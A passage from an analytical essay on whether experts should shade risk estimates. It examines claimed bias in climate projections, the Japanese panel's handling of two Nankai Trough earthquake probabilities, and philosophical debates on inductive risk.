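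### Caution, or a preference for what can be calculated?

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the blog RealClimate, called this evidence "weak tea". He thought the examples showed a bias towards quantitative over qualitative reasoning and a need for better caveats on predictions that depend on particular conditions. His explanation fits the ice sheet case well. Scientists left out faster ice flow because they had no method they trusted for calculating it, and they could have done so even if they had no dislike of drama. The ozone warning was based on sound chemistry, but it depended on cold weather.

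Schmidt also pointed out that plenty of scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s two researchers extended a curve to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. Schmidt, one of their critics, objected to the lack of physics behind the claim, not to its drama. In 2008 another group predicted imminent global cooling, a claim that was just as dramatic and also poorly supported.

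These examples are of individuals, though, and Brysse and colleagues suspected that the tendency was stronger in groups writing a joint report. A commenter called "stefan" on Schmidt's post defended the reticence thesis on similar grounds. He thought that people who make bold predictions are exceptions, that colleagues ridicule those who take such risks, and that consensus writing favours whatever most of the authors can accept.

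Another commenter, Urs Neu, showed how the estimates could still be biased even if Schmidt's explanation was right. If scientists avoid estimating anything they can't simulate, their worst cases leave out poorly understood dangers. These omissions are neutral only if the missing processes are as likely to reduce the danger as to increase it. Faster ice flow and thawing permafrost would both have increased it. So the published figures could have been too low on average even if no author was trying to avoid drama.

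A more serious weakness in Brysse and colleagues' argument is how they chose their cases. They relied on predictions that other people had already decided to check, which they acknowledged were a small part of the total. The four main reviews they cite also overlap. All four include the sea-level error, so counting each review separately counts that error four times.

They also describe how geologists in the 1980s and 1990s resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. This suggests that scientists have the habit even when no industry or political party is pressuring them. But a fair sample would also include dramatic theories that geologists resisted and that turned out to be wrong.

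### The worst case that became the usual case

In the early 2000s, carbon dioxide emissions were tracking the highest scenarios that researchers had drawn up in 1999. Brysse and colleagues listed this as fitting the pattern of underestimation, but noted that nobody had designed the scenarios for short-term accuracy. In 2011, after emissions had grown by about 30% in a decade, researchers published a new and very high scenario called RCP8.5. People who argue that climate scientists overstate the danger now use that scenario as their main example.

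A scenario is an account of how emissions might develop, which climate modellers use to calculate warming. In the scenario RCP8.5, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows about fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that its creators chose it from around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without new climate policy. Many people who used it, however, described it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Readers made a similar mistake in the earlier example, when they took "up to 30%" to mean that the risk was 30%, but here many of the misled readers were scientists.

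Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) found in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, made up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's two latest reports on the impacts of climate change.

In 2017 two researchers questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to produce the emissions in the worst-case scenario. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting it as the most likely outcome. In April 2026 the team that designs scenarios for the next round of climate modelling dropped it. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judged emissions that high to be "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. They defined a plausible scenario as one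 with a non-negligible likelihood, called plausibility "a subjective judgment", and gave no probabilities.

Hausfather and colleagues estimate that RCP8.5 would bring about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, and that the new medium scenario, which follows current policies, would bring about 2.8°C. They attribute roughly 0.7°C of the difference to real progress in climate policy and technology, because the average scenario without new policy implied about 3.5°C. The remaining 1°C is how much people overstated the warming when they took RCP8.5 as the normal result of inaction. This split is approximate, since nobody knows which path the world would have followed.

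The scenario designers have dropped the lowest scenario as well as the highest, and no longer find either credible. The new lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*. Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, that "we are in a much worse situation" than 15 years ago.

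Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. Under the medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues give a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C in 2100, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. Under the new high scenario, in which governments reverse their climate policies, the central figure is 3.3°C and the range extends to 4.4°C. Those calculations used placeholder emissions. Pielke (2026) reported in July that the final version of the highest scenario had less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. In September, Pielke's *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (2026) put median warming across the scenarios he considers plausible at 2.1°C. None of those scenarios had a median above 3°C.

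The end date also matters. Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that current policies carry about a 25% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150, a figure based on Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, accused them of bringing RCP8.5 back indirectly. The scenarios' designers modelled energy use and the economy only to 2100, then extended the emissions by simple rules so that researchers could study slow changes in the climate. Pielke is right that the 25% depends on emissions following one of these extensions, and no one has estimated how likely that is. But warming will continue as long as people emit more carbon dioxide than they remove, so stopping every calculation at 2100 would leave out part of the danger.

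In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) pointed out that the IPCC doesn't develop climate scenarios and had made no such admission. By September the Trump administration was proposing to remove most references to the highest scenarios from the government's National Climate Assessment. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, called this a serious mistake. Scientists had too often presented a worst-case scenario as the expected future, and now it might be dropped even as a worst case.

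### The Climate Endgame exchange

In August 2022, after the first doubts about RCP8.5 but before its retirement, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists should investigate whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They called the subject "dangerously underexplored".

Kemp and colleagues relied partly on text mining, in which software counts how often a set of documents mentions a topic. It showed that IPCC reports covered warming of 3°C or more less than its likelihood warranted, and that their coverage had shifted over time towards 2°C and below. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports was about catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues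 attributed the neglect to the Paris Agreement's focus on 1.5°C and 2°C, the difficulty of studying complicated chains of events, and the habit of erring on the side of least drama.

They were fairly careful about RCP8.5, writing that it was the closest match to cumulative emissions so far but might not remain so as renewables became cheaper. One of their illustrations used SSP3-7.0, a scenario with somewhat lower emissions, together with high population growth. It showed about two billion people living by 2070 in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today.

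Burgess and colleagues replied that October. They agreed that catastrophic scenarios deserved study, but thought that scientists and the public already gave them too much weight. Their main evidence was that half of the scenario mentions in the count were of futures that they said experts now widely considered implausible. They put SSP3-7.0 in the same category, because it assumes that the world still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They proposed SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end case, under which the IPCC expects 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming. Projections of economic damage at those temperatures range from about 2% to 15% of global output in 2100, and even on pessimistic assumptions income per person more than doubles in most countries.

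They also argued that overstating a danger can do harm. False predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to cruel policies, including forced sterilisation programmes and China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey, 45% of young people said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. This is weaker evidence, because the survey can't separate distress about exaggerated scenarios from distress about accurate ones.

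In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues rejected scenario counts as a measure of how much attention researchers give to catastrophe. A scenario like SSP5-8.5 specifies emissions, and a researcher can use it to calculate crop yields without asking whether governments would fall or wars begin. They accepted that emissions on that scale looked unlikely, but said the same temperatures could still arise if the climate responded more strongly than expected or if emissions continued for longer. They also distinguished high warming from catastrophe, because more moderate warming could be catastrophic for a fragile society.

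To show how the danger can add up, they listed five layers where disaster might occur: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% at each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of avoiding it at all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

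The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% and the number of layers are both assumptions. With ten layers the same method gives nearly 10%. Carlsmith's estimate had the reverse problem, because adding steps that all had to happen lowered the total. Kemp and colleagues remark that the layers are not really independent, as if this made 5% a cautious figure. If each layer keeps its 1% chance of disaster, dependence can't raise the total above 5%, and it could lower it to 1% if the disasters always come together. Dependence could raise the total above 5% only by raising the chance within a layer, for example if severe impacts made societies more fragile, and in that case the 1% was too low to begin with.

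The two sides were measuring attention in different ways, and each relied partly on counts that its own members had helped to make.

| What the researchers counted | Who relied on it | Result | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of each emissions scenario in IPCC impact reports | Burgess and colleagues | About half were of RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 | Whether the studies looked at social collapse or mass death |
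| Mentions of each level of warming in IPCC reports | Kemp and colleagues | 3°C and above appeared less than its likelihood warranted | How likely such warming is |
| Climate and health papers discussing extreme or systemic risks | Kemp and colleagues | 9% | What the right share would be |

All these counts can be accurate. Scientists may have often modeled extreme emissions but seldom studied what would happen to societies under severe stress. The second count also depends on how likely high warming is, which is itself in dispute. If warming above 3°C has become less likely since 2022, as the newer scenarios suggest, the same amount of coverage is closer to what that warming deserves.

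### Errors in both directions

Whether climate scientists have understated or overstated the danger depends on the quantity they estimated, and for sea level it also depends on the year of the report.

| Quantity | What scientists projected | What happened, or what they now think | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and sea level | The IPCC's central figures in 1990 | Both rose less | Too high |
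| Temperature | The IPCC's next three reports, taken together | Warming was in line with them | Little or none |
| Sea level | Less than 2 mm a year, in the 2001 report | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Arctic summer sea ice | The models behind the 2007 report | The ice shrank faster | Too low |
| Emissions to 2100 | RCP8.5, when presented as business as usual | Implausible | Too high |

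A reader who learned about the sea-level error might raise every climate projection by the same proportion, about 65%. That would turn the new medium scenario's 2.8°C into 4.6°C, which is slightly above what RCP8.5 implied and far outside the scenario's own range. Another reader, who had heard only about RCP8.5, might cut every projection by 38%, the difference between RCP8.5 and the medium scenario. The 2001 sea-level projection, already too low, would then fall from about 2 millimetres a year to about 1.2.

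Errors can also offset each other. A modeller who overestimates carbon dioxide emissions and underestimates how strongly the climate responds to them may still predict the temperature correctly. Correcting only the estimate of the climate's response would then make the temperature forecast worse.

### How to test for a bias

A fair test would start with a complete list or random sample of the numerical projections in past IPCC reports, compiled before anyone checked the outcomes. An analyst would then record whether each outcome was more or less harmful than the central estimate. If the projections were unbiased, about half the outcomes should fall on each side, and about one in twenty should be worse than a stated 95th percentile. Related quantities would have to count as one case. For example, ocean warming and melting ice both raise sea level, so errors in projecting all three might have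 a single cause. Recalculating old temperature projections with actual emissions would also help separate errors about how the climate responds from errors about how much people would emit.

This could reveal a consistent error but not the reason for it. The ice sheet case can't identify the reason either, because scientists would have left out faster ice flow whether they disliked drama or preferred to rely on calculation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could look for processes that nobody could calculate at the time and that would have made the outcome milder. Scientists who prefer calculation would leave these out as readily as they left out faster ice flow, so their projections would tend to be too alarming. Scientists who dislike drama would be more inclined to include them.

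Neither method would show whether authors had shaded their figures. To find that out, someone would have to ask them for their private estimates and compare these with the group's published figure. It would be best to ask both before and after the group's discussions, since an author may sincerely move towards colleagues' views. If the private estimates after the discussions were still worse than the published figure, that would be good evidence of shading down, while milder private estimates would suggest shading up. This comparison doesn't require waiting for an outcome, so it would work even for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

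## What happened when Japan gave prominence to the higher of two earthquake estimates?

A Japanese government panel had two estimates of the chance of a great earthquake and put only the higher one in the summary of its 2013 report. It kept minutes of the argument over that choice. Critics of climate scientists had no such record of authors discussing how a published figure would look, so they mostly had to guess why it was low or high.

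The earthquake would strike along the Nankai Trough, an 800-kilometre undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides under another. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), counts at least nine such earthquakes of roughly magnitude 8 to 9 since 684. The last was in 1946. The government estimates that the worst case would kill about 298,000 people and cost 292 trillion yen.

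The panel is the Earthquake Research Committee, part of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which the government founded after an earthquake devastated Kobe in 1995. The committee's standard forecast is the probability of an earthquake within the next 30 years.

### Two models and one harbour

Both the panel's models assume that strain builds up between the plates until they slip. They differ on whether the size of the last slip helps to predict when the next one will come. In the time-predictable model, a bigger slip releases more strain, which then takes longer to build up again. The panel judges the size of each slip by how far the ground rose at Murotsu, a port in Kochi Prefecture. It rose about 1.8 metres in 1707, and the next great earthquake came 147 years later. It rose about 1.2 metres in 1854, and the next one came after 92 years. In both cases, there was roughly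 a year of waiting for every 12 or 13 millimetres of uplift. The ground rose 1.15 metres in 1946, from which the panel calculated a wait of about 88 years, putting the next earthquake around 2035.

The other model, Brownian passage time (BPT), uses only the dates of past earthquakes. The panel applies it to most other offshore earthquakes in Japan. The six Nankai earthquakes since 1361 came 117 years apart on average, so a seventh at the same interval would come around 2063.

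Each model's date is approximate, but the gap between the dates explains most of the gap between the probabilities. A 30-year forecast made in 2013 ran to 2043, a period that included the time-predictable model's date but ended 20 years before the other model's. The time-predictable model gave a probability of 60% to 70%, and the other model gave about 20%. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), an overview of a later revision, puts the other model's probability at 10% to 30%, depending on which past earthquakes the calculation includes.

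Many seismologists distrusted the harbour data. Manabu Hashimoto listed the problems in *Is it valid to apply time predictable model* (2020). The old documents don't explain how people measured the depth of the port, or at what time of day, which matters because of the tides. One measurement came 50 years after the 1707 earthquake. When Hashimoto simulated errors of 30 centimetres in the two older figures and 10 centimetres in the newest, the expected date of the next earthquake ranged from the 2020s to the 2050s.

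The model's inventors still defend it. Shimazaki, Nakata and Shibata (2025), in *History of Coseismic Uplifts at Port of Murotsu*, re-examined the records and estimated uplifts of 1.97, 1.21 and 1.10 metres, which fit the model better than the original figures did. They expect the next earthquake around 2030. But three earthquakes provide only two completed intervals at Murotsu, too few to test any rule well.

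### The meetings of 2012 and 2013

Keiichi Ozawa, a reporter for the newspaper Chunichi Shimbun, obtained the minutes and described them in a 2019 series that The Japan Times ran in English. Seismologists and disaster-prevention specialists had met in December 2012 and February 2013 to discuss a draft summary that contained only the high figure. The draft did not mention that the panel used the time-predictable model only for the Nankai Trough, or that its usual model would lower the probability to about 20%. The seismologists wanted the summary to include both figures.

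In December an official from the education ministry, which oversees the panel's work, offered four options. The panel could publish no probability, only the 20% (as the most scientifically accurate figure available), both figures, or both with a mark showing which was more official. The disaster-prevention experts rejected all four, according to Ozawa. In February the officials came back with four more:

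1. Give both figures.
2. Give the high figure as the main one and the low figure for reference.
3. Leave out the low figure, as in the draft.
4. Demote the high figure to a reference and leave out the low one.

The people at the meeting chose the third option, although the officials had warned that the seismologists most wanted to avoid it because it "poses a huge problem from a scientific viewpoint".

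Panel members at first leaned towards giving both figures. One thought this would cause little trouble, since the panel could ask governments to base their precautions on the higher one. Another said that reporters would ask about the low figure and that the panel couldn't hide it. The discussion turned against giving both after a member argued strongly that securing a budget came first. Someone else feared public confusion if new research suddenly cut the figure to 10% or 20%. Another suggested leaving the low figure out for now, to allow time to brief reporters on the science. One member did not want it anywhere in the report, warning that "that would become the headline". The low figure ended up in the explanatory notes.

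### What the minutes establish

The minutes show that the members knew about the lower figure, that officials told them leaving it out was scientifically problematic, and that at least one member made an argument about budgets. One quoted remark is "First and foremost, we need to secure the budget".

Ozawa also writes that the disaster-prevention experts wanted to secure budgets for themselves, and that the authorities appear to have manipulated data, which he calls "tantamount to treason against the public and science". But the minutes don't name the speakers, so it is hard to tell who wanted what, or how many people were on each side. A member who wanted money for sea walls and evacuation towers was not necessarily seeking it for a personal project. The quotations also show people deciding where in a report to put a result, not altering data.

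Hashimoto's account supports the main part of the story. He writes that most scientists in the working group opposed the time-predictable model and recommended the one based on average intervals, but were then overruled in a discussion between scientists and practitioners. He was less angry than Ozawa about the outcome, because the shortest known interval is about 90 years and he thought it might be reasonable to put precautions first. But he objected that the report did not explain how the panel had reached its decision, which left readers believing that the number came from science alone.

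The panel's explanation, in its 2025 overview, does not mention money. The panel says that it had not judged either model better in 2013, and that it kept the time-predictable model for the summary because its first report, in 2001, had used it. The 2013 report did contain one sign of doubt. The panel had graded the reliability of its forecasts since 2003 but gave this one no grade, partly because the probability model was not established. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版）の一部改訂について* (2025) reprints the passage. Few readers would infer from a missing grade that another model gave a probability one-third as high.

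The published headline gave a higher probability than the best estimate of the scientists who preferred the lower figure. It is harder to say that the panel as a whole overstated the probability, because it had not agreed on a best estimate. The panel could have presented 60% to 70% as a planning value, with the 20% beside it. The member who suggested asking governments to use the higher figure had proposed something close to this.

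### From 60% to "about 80%"

After 2013 the panel updated the high figure and left the low one alone.

| Date of forecast | Headline 30-year probability | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 40% to 50%, for two parts of the trough separately | None |
| 2013 | 60% to 70% | 10% to 30%, in the notes |
| 2014 | About 70% | Not updated |
| 2018 | 70% to 80% | Not updated |
| January 2025 | About 80% | Not updated |
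| September 2025 | 60% to 90% or higher | 20% to 50%, in the main text |

The probability rose between 2013 and January 2025 because time passed without an earthquake. With each year, the 30-year period covered more of the time in which the model made an earthquake likely. Rounding made some of the increases look bigger than they were. In January 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported that the probability had risen to "around 80%" from between 70% and 80%. The unrounded range, which The Express Tribune (2025) published, had risen from 74–81% to 75–82%.

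### Two figures in September 2025

Ozawa had meanwhile become involved in the research. Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano (2023) re-examined the harbour's old records in *Reexamination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port based on the Kubono Documents*. In 2024 Hashimoto and colleagues published an estimate of the 1707 uplift with its margin of error, which prompted the panel to reopen its calculation.

The panel replaced the time-predictable model with a hybrid. The hybrid still assumes that a bigger slip means a longer wait, but it also allows strain to build up unevenly and treats the harbour measurements as uncertain. For example, it puts the 1707 uplift at 1.83 metres with a standard deviation of 0.51. After running 100,000 calculations, the panel reported a range of "60% to 90% or higher", which had a 70% chance of containing the right probability if the hybrid model is correct. The same procedure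 with the BPT model gave 20% to 50%. This time the panel put both ranges in the main text.

The new high range looked more alarming than the old 80%, although its average was lower. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *第9回広報検討部会 議事要旨* (2025) is the official record of a July 2025 meeting of the subcommittee that advises on publicity. There the panel's chair, Naoshi Hirata, described the hybrid model's results as averaging about 70%, with the most frequent value close to 100% and some values as low as 10% or 20%. A Cabinet Office representative warned that people would notice a rise from 80 to 90, and wanted the announcement to make clear that nobody had observed any new sign of danger. The Nation's *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025) has the kind of headline he was worried about, although the article explains that the risk had not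 increased.

Hirata told the subcommittee that a single answer would have been best, but that two models were as far as seismology could get. The panel had found no scientific reason to prefer either. JST's article adds that it is incorrect to merge the results into "20% to 90% or higher". Each range depends on its own model being right, so the 70% chance attached to each would not carry over to a merged range. A merged range would also include 55%, which neither original range includes, and would hide that the models disagree mainly over whether to trust the harbour data. Readers could weight and combine the two models, as the author with three models did above, but the panel offered no weights.

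### Why the panel still stressed the higher figure

The panel classes offshore earthquakes by their 30-year probability and puts any at 26% or more in the top class, Rank III. It put both Nankai estimates there. The bottom of the lower estimate's range is below 26%, but most of the range is above it. The 20% estimate that the panel left out of its 2013 summary would also have been below the cut-off. By 2025, the lower estimate would no longer have moved the earthquake out of the top class, which may have made it easier to publish.

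The panel strongly recommended that national and local governments tell residents about Rank III first. If governments needed a number, it advised them to stress the higher one, on the principle "when in doubt, act". It also pointed out that the new high range included the old 80%, so the revision did not undermine existing disaster plans. The higher figure was now much more like a planning value than in 2013, because readers could see the lower estimate and the reason for choosing the higher one.

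Members of the publicity subcommittee disagreed about that reason. Kazuyuki Nakagawa, a journalist, argued that since the 2011 tsunami government policy had been to prepare for the worst that science considers possible, so the panel could simply go on using 90%. Atsushi Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor, replied that the precautionary principle is about disasters that are rare but enormous, and doesn't settle which of two models' probabilities to use. Pressing the argument too far would lead to contradictions, he warned, and it would be better to ask people to prepare for an earthquake that could come at any time. Planning for the largest plausible tsunami is a decision about how high to build a wall. It doesn't make the tsunami more likely. (Whether the cost of being wrong should ever change a stated probability is a general question, and a later section takes it up.)

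Hirata wanted to vary the emphasis by audience. He would tell the public to be ready at any time but to live normally, since the earthquake might not come within 30 years. He would tell officials on exposed coasts that the most frequent value was close to 100%, so they should give the work top priority. He feared a panic if newspapers printed only the 100% figure. Nakagawa and another journalist, Minako Takizawa, thought different messages for different groups would cause confusion, and Takizawa added that they could feed conspiracy theories online.

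### The response of local governments

Several local leaders disliked having two figures. According to Tokyo Weekender, Shizuoka mayor Takashi Namba called the gap between them "extremely confusing" for citizens and asked the national government for a clearer explanation. Tokoname mayor Tatsuya Ito worried that the wider range would make people less alert to disasters. An official from Wakayama Prefecture also feared confusion, and one from Kochi expected to focus on the higher probability.

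These complaints show that the announcement made officials' work harder. The mayors were predicting how residents would react, so their complaints aren't evidence that residents became confused or stopped preparing. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion has surveyed the public about the revision, and its staff presented preliminary results at a meeting on 23 March 2026. *広報検討部会の活動状況* (2026) includes an account of the meeting that mentions the survey but not what people answered.

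Some of the confusion probably came from the delay, because people had heard only the high figure for twelve years and had come to expect one number. The member who worried in 2013 about a sudden drop to 10% or 20% had foreseen the problem, but leaving out the low figure postponed it and gave people time to get used to the high one. Many readers abroad still see just one range. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) gave the government's probability beneath its headline as "60 to 90 per cent or higher" and didn't mention the other range there.

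### Did the high figure help people prepare?

The best argument for the 2013 decision is that it may have reduced future deaths by keeping money and attention on a disaster that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The evidence for this is mixed. In the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026), a collection of papers on Nankai forecasts and disaster planning, the earthquake engineer Nobuo Fukuwa recalls that the government had aimed to cut expected deaths by 80% and destroyed buildings by half within ten years. The estimated worst-case death toll fell by only about 8%, from 323,000 to 298,000, and the comparison is rough because the government updated its ground and terrain data between the two estimates.

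Fukuwa thinks that public works reduced the danger, but that households and businesses fell behind on strengthening buildings and that people along the coast were not ready enough to evacuate. This fits the idea that a high probability helps secure public budgets but does less to change what people do at home. It doesn't prove that idea, since nobody knows how much would have been done if the headline had given 20%, or both figures together.

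Many people may hardly notice the probabilities. Tanaka told the publicity subcommittee about a survey done after the 2024 earthquake on the Noto Peninsula, on the other side of the country from the trough. Only 5.2% of respondents had heard the headquarters' warning beforehand, and only about 5% of the reasons people gave for expecting a large earthquake involved its national hazard map. He thought this small group mattered a great deal, because it probably included community leaders and the local officials who explain the risk to everyone else. They are also the people most likely to feel misled if they discover the panel left out a figure.

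The education ministry first told Ozawa that some of the minutes did not exist. After he found references to them in other documents and asked again, it released them with parts blacked out, saying that publication could bring a flood of phone calls and disrupt officials' work. In July 2025, Hirata denied that the panel had hidden anything, saying that the full report was on its website. He accepted that the way the panel chose the figure for the yearly table had been opaque, but rejected the charge that the old figure was too high.

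The emphasis on one region may also have made people elsewhere feel safe. Ozawa reports that before the earthquakes in Kumamoto in 2016 and Hokkaido in 2018, local governments there had been trying to attract businesses by advertising a lower earthquake risk than in the Nankai region. Both prefectures suspended their campaigns afterwards. Survivors in disaster areas often told him they had been unprepared because they thought the next earthquake would be in the Nankai Trough.

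Kumamoto and Hokkaido might have advertised themselves in the same way even if the headline probability for the Nankai Trough had been 20%, and a low probability never meant that a region was safe. But the panel had made the comparison unfair by using a special model for the Nankai Trough alone, which roughly tripled its figure. Partly for this reason, *Is the Long-Term Probability of the Occurrence of Large Earthquakes* (2022) recommends using average intervals for the Nankai Trough too.

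In the Seismological Society's collection, Yoshihiro Hiramatsu, a seismologist at Kanazawa University, describes a similar problem that involved no dispute over models. The panel had given a fault under the city of Kanazawa a fairly high probability, and local media covered it heavily. The panel had not assessed any faults in the north of the nearby Noto Peninsula, so the risk there looked low. In 2007, while Hiramatsu was wondering how to warn the people of Noto that the attention to Kanazawa might be misleading them, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck the peninsula.

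## Should the cost of being wrong change the number?

The Japanese panel told governments to stress its higher figure because being unprepared for a great earthquake would be worse than preparing too soon. Many authors apply the same reasoning to the probability itself. If underestimating a danger could lead to deaths, and overestimating it would mostly cost money, a responsible author should perhaps report a number towards the high end.

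The risk analyst Adam Finkel defended a version of this view in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 report by the US National Research Council. He imagined a traveller who doesn't know whether the queue at the airport will take no time or 20 minutes. She will allow more than ten minutes for it, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. If each minute late is nine times as bad for her as each minute early, she does best by allowing enough time to be punctual on 90% of such trips.

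The same reasoning can also justify a lower number, because precautions can cause harm too. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) pointed out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. An evacuation can kill hospital patients, and a false alarm may lead people to ignore the next warning. An author who worries most about those harms could report 1% instead of 2% and defend the lower number as prudent.

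### Rudner, Jeffrey and inductive risk

Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1950s. Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

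Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A how bad it is to accept it if it is false, and R how bad it is to reject it if it is true. Accepting is better when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, that is, when p is greater than A/(A + R). If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the manufacturer should release it only when the probability of safety is above 99.9%. If shipping bad buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 75%. How bad each error is determines how high p has to be, but doesn't affect p itself.

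Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave each decision to the person who has to make it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the chance of contamination is 1%, and that the physician will tolerate 0.01% and the veterinarian 5%. Calling the batch safe would expose the child to too much risk, but calling it unsafe would deny the monkey a vaccine that met the veterinarian's standard. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for those with less at stake.

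The example also gives a reason not to shade the estimate. A scientist who reports 6% out of caution doesn't protect the child, because the physician would already have refused at 1%. The higher number only leads the veterinarian to throw the vaccine away.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, so the same question about the consequences of error arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability. He also admitted that electrodynamics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. He wrote that these difficulties might refute his own position but would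 not show that Rudner was right.

Jeffrey seems right that someone can have a credence of 5% without first accepting a theory about what the probability is. But to publish the 5%, the author has to decide that the analysis is good enough to release, and the stakes matter to that decision. An estimate that could trigger an evacuation deserves more checking than one that will settle a bet between friends. More checking might move the estimate in either direction, though, so high stakes alone are not a reason to raise or lower it.

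### Values in the data

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists risk errors with social consequences when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, long before they accept a theory. When they test whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, for example, they must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals to count as real. For a given experiment, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers.

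Douglas's main case is a 1978 study in which scientists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different tumour counts. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy may leave people exposed. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she adds that an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

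Douglas doesn't think scientists can avoid value judgements by attaching error estimates to everything. Epidemiologists often rely on death certificates, for example, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well. Even with a good error estimate, someone still has to make a value judgement about whether the estimate is reliable enough.

She also argues that values can help decide how much evidence to demand, but "cannot act in place of evidence". A scientist who fears missing a cancer may reasonably ask for stronger proof before calling a slide healthy. But an author who believes 2% after weighing everything and shades it to 4% has no evidence for the extra two points. So even the best-known modern critic of value-free science gives little support to adjusting a finished estimate.

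*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid most of these judgements by saying less. They can report results under several models, give ranges, or state what follows if a certain assumption holds. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns. In reply to Douglas, Betz grants that such a statement could still be wrong, but only in the way that any well-established fact could be. For the rat livers, a report could give the tumour rate under each group's reading. However, the safest statements may be the least useful, and in the extreme case the scientists would only be admitting that they don't know.

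An author who must lead with one figure can't use Betz's solution for it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, because of the form in which they must communicate. An author who has a defensible range of 1% to 30% but can give only one number is in a similar position. Other philosophers still side with Jeffrey, at least in part. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply anew, while Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideal reasoner would not have to make such value judgements but sometimes ought to.

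The philosopher Stephen John thinks scientists should hold their public claims to one high standard of evidence, whatever the stakes of a particular issue, so that nearly everyone can rely on them even though people's values differ widely. In *The Politics of Certainty*, he adds that policy-makers should sometimes act on claims that fall short of this standard, and he reinterprets the precautionary principle as a rule for when they may do so. He also thinks fairness gives policy-makers reasons to be very reluctant to act on such claims.

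John's proposal depends on policy-makers hearing about the claims that fall short of the standard. The climate scientists who left faster ice flow out of their sea-level total also had a high standard, and many readers took the total as the likely rise. Authors can hold a high standard for asserting that something will happen and still report a 5% chance that it will. If they apply the standard to the 5% as well and leave it out, readers may assume the chance is zero.

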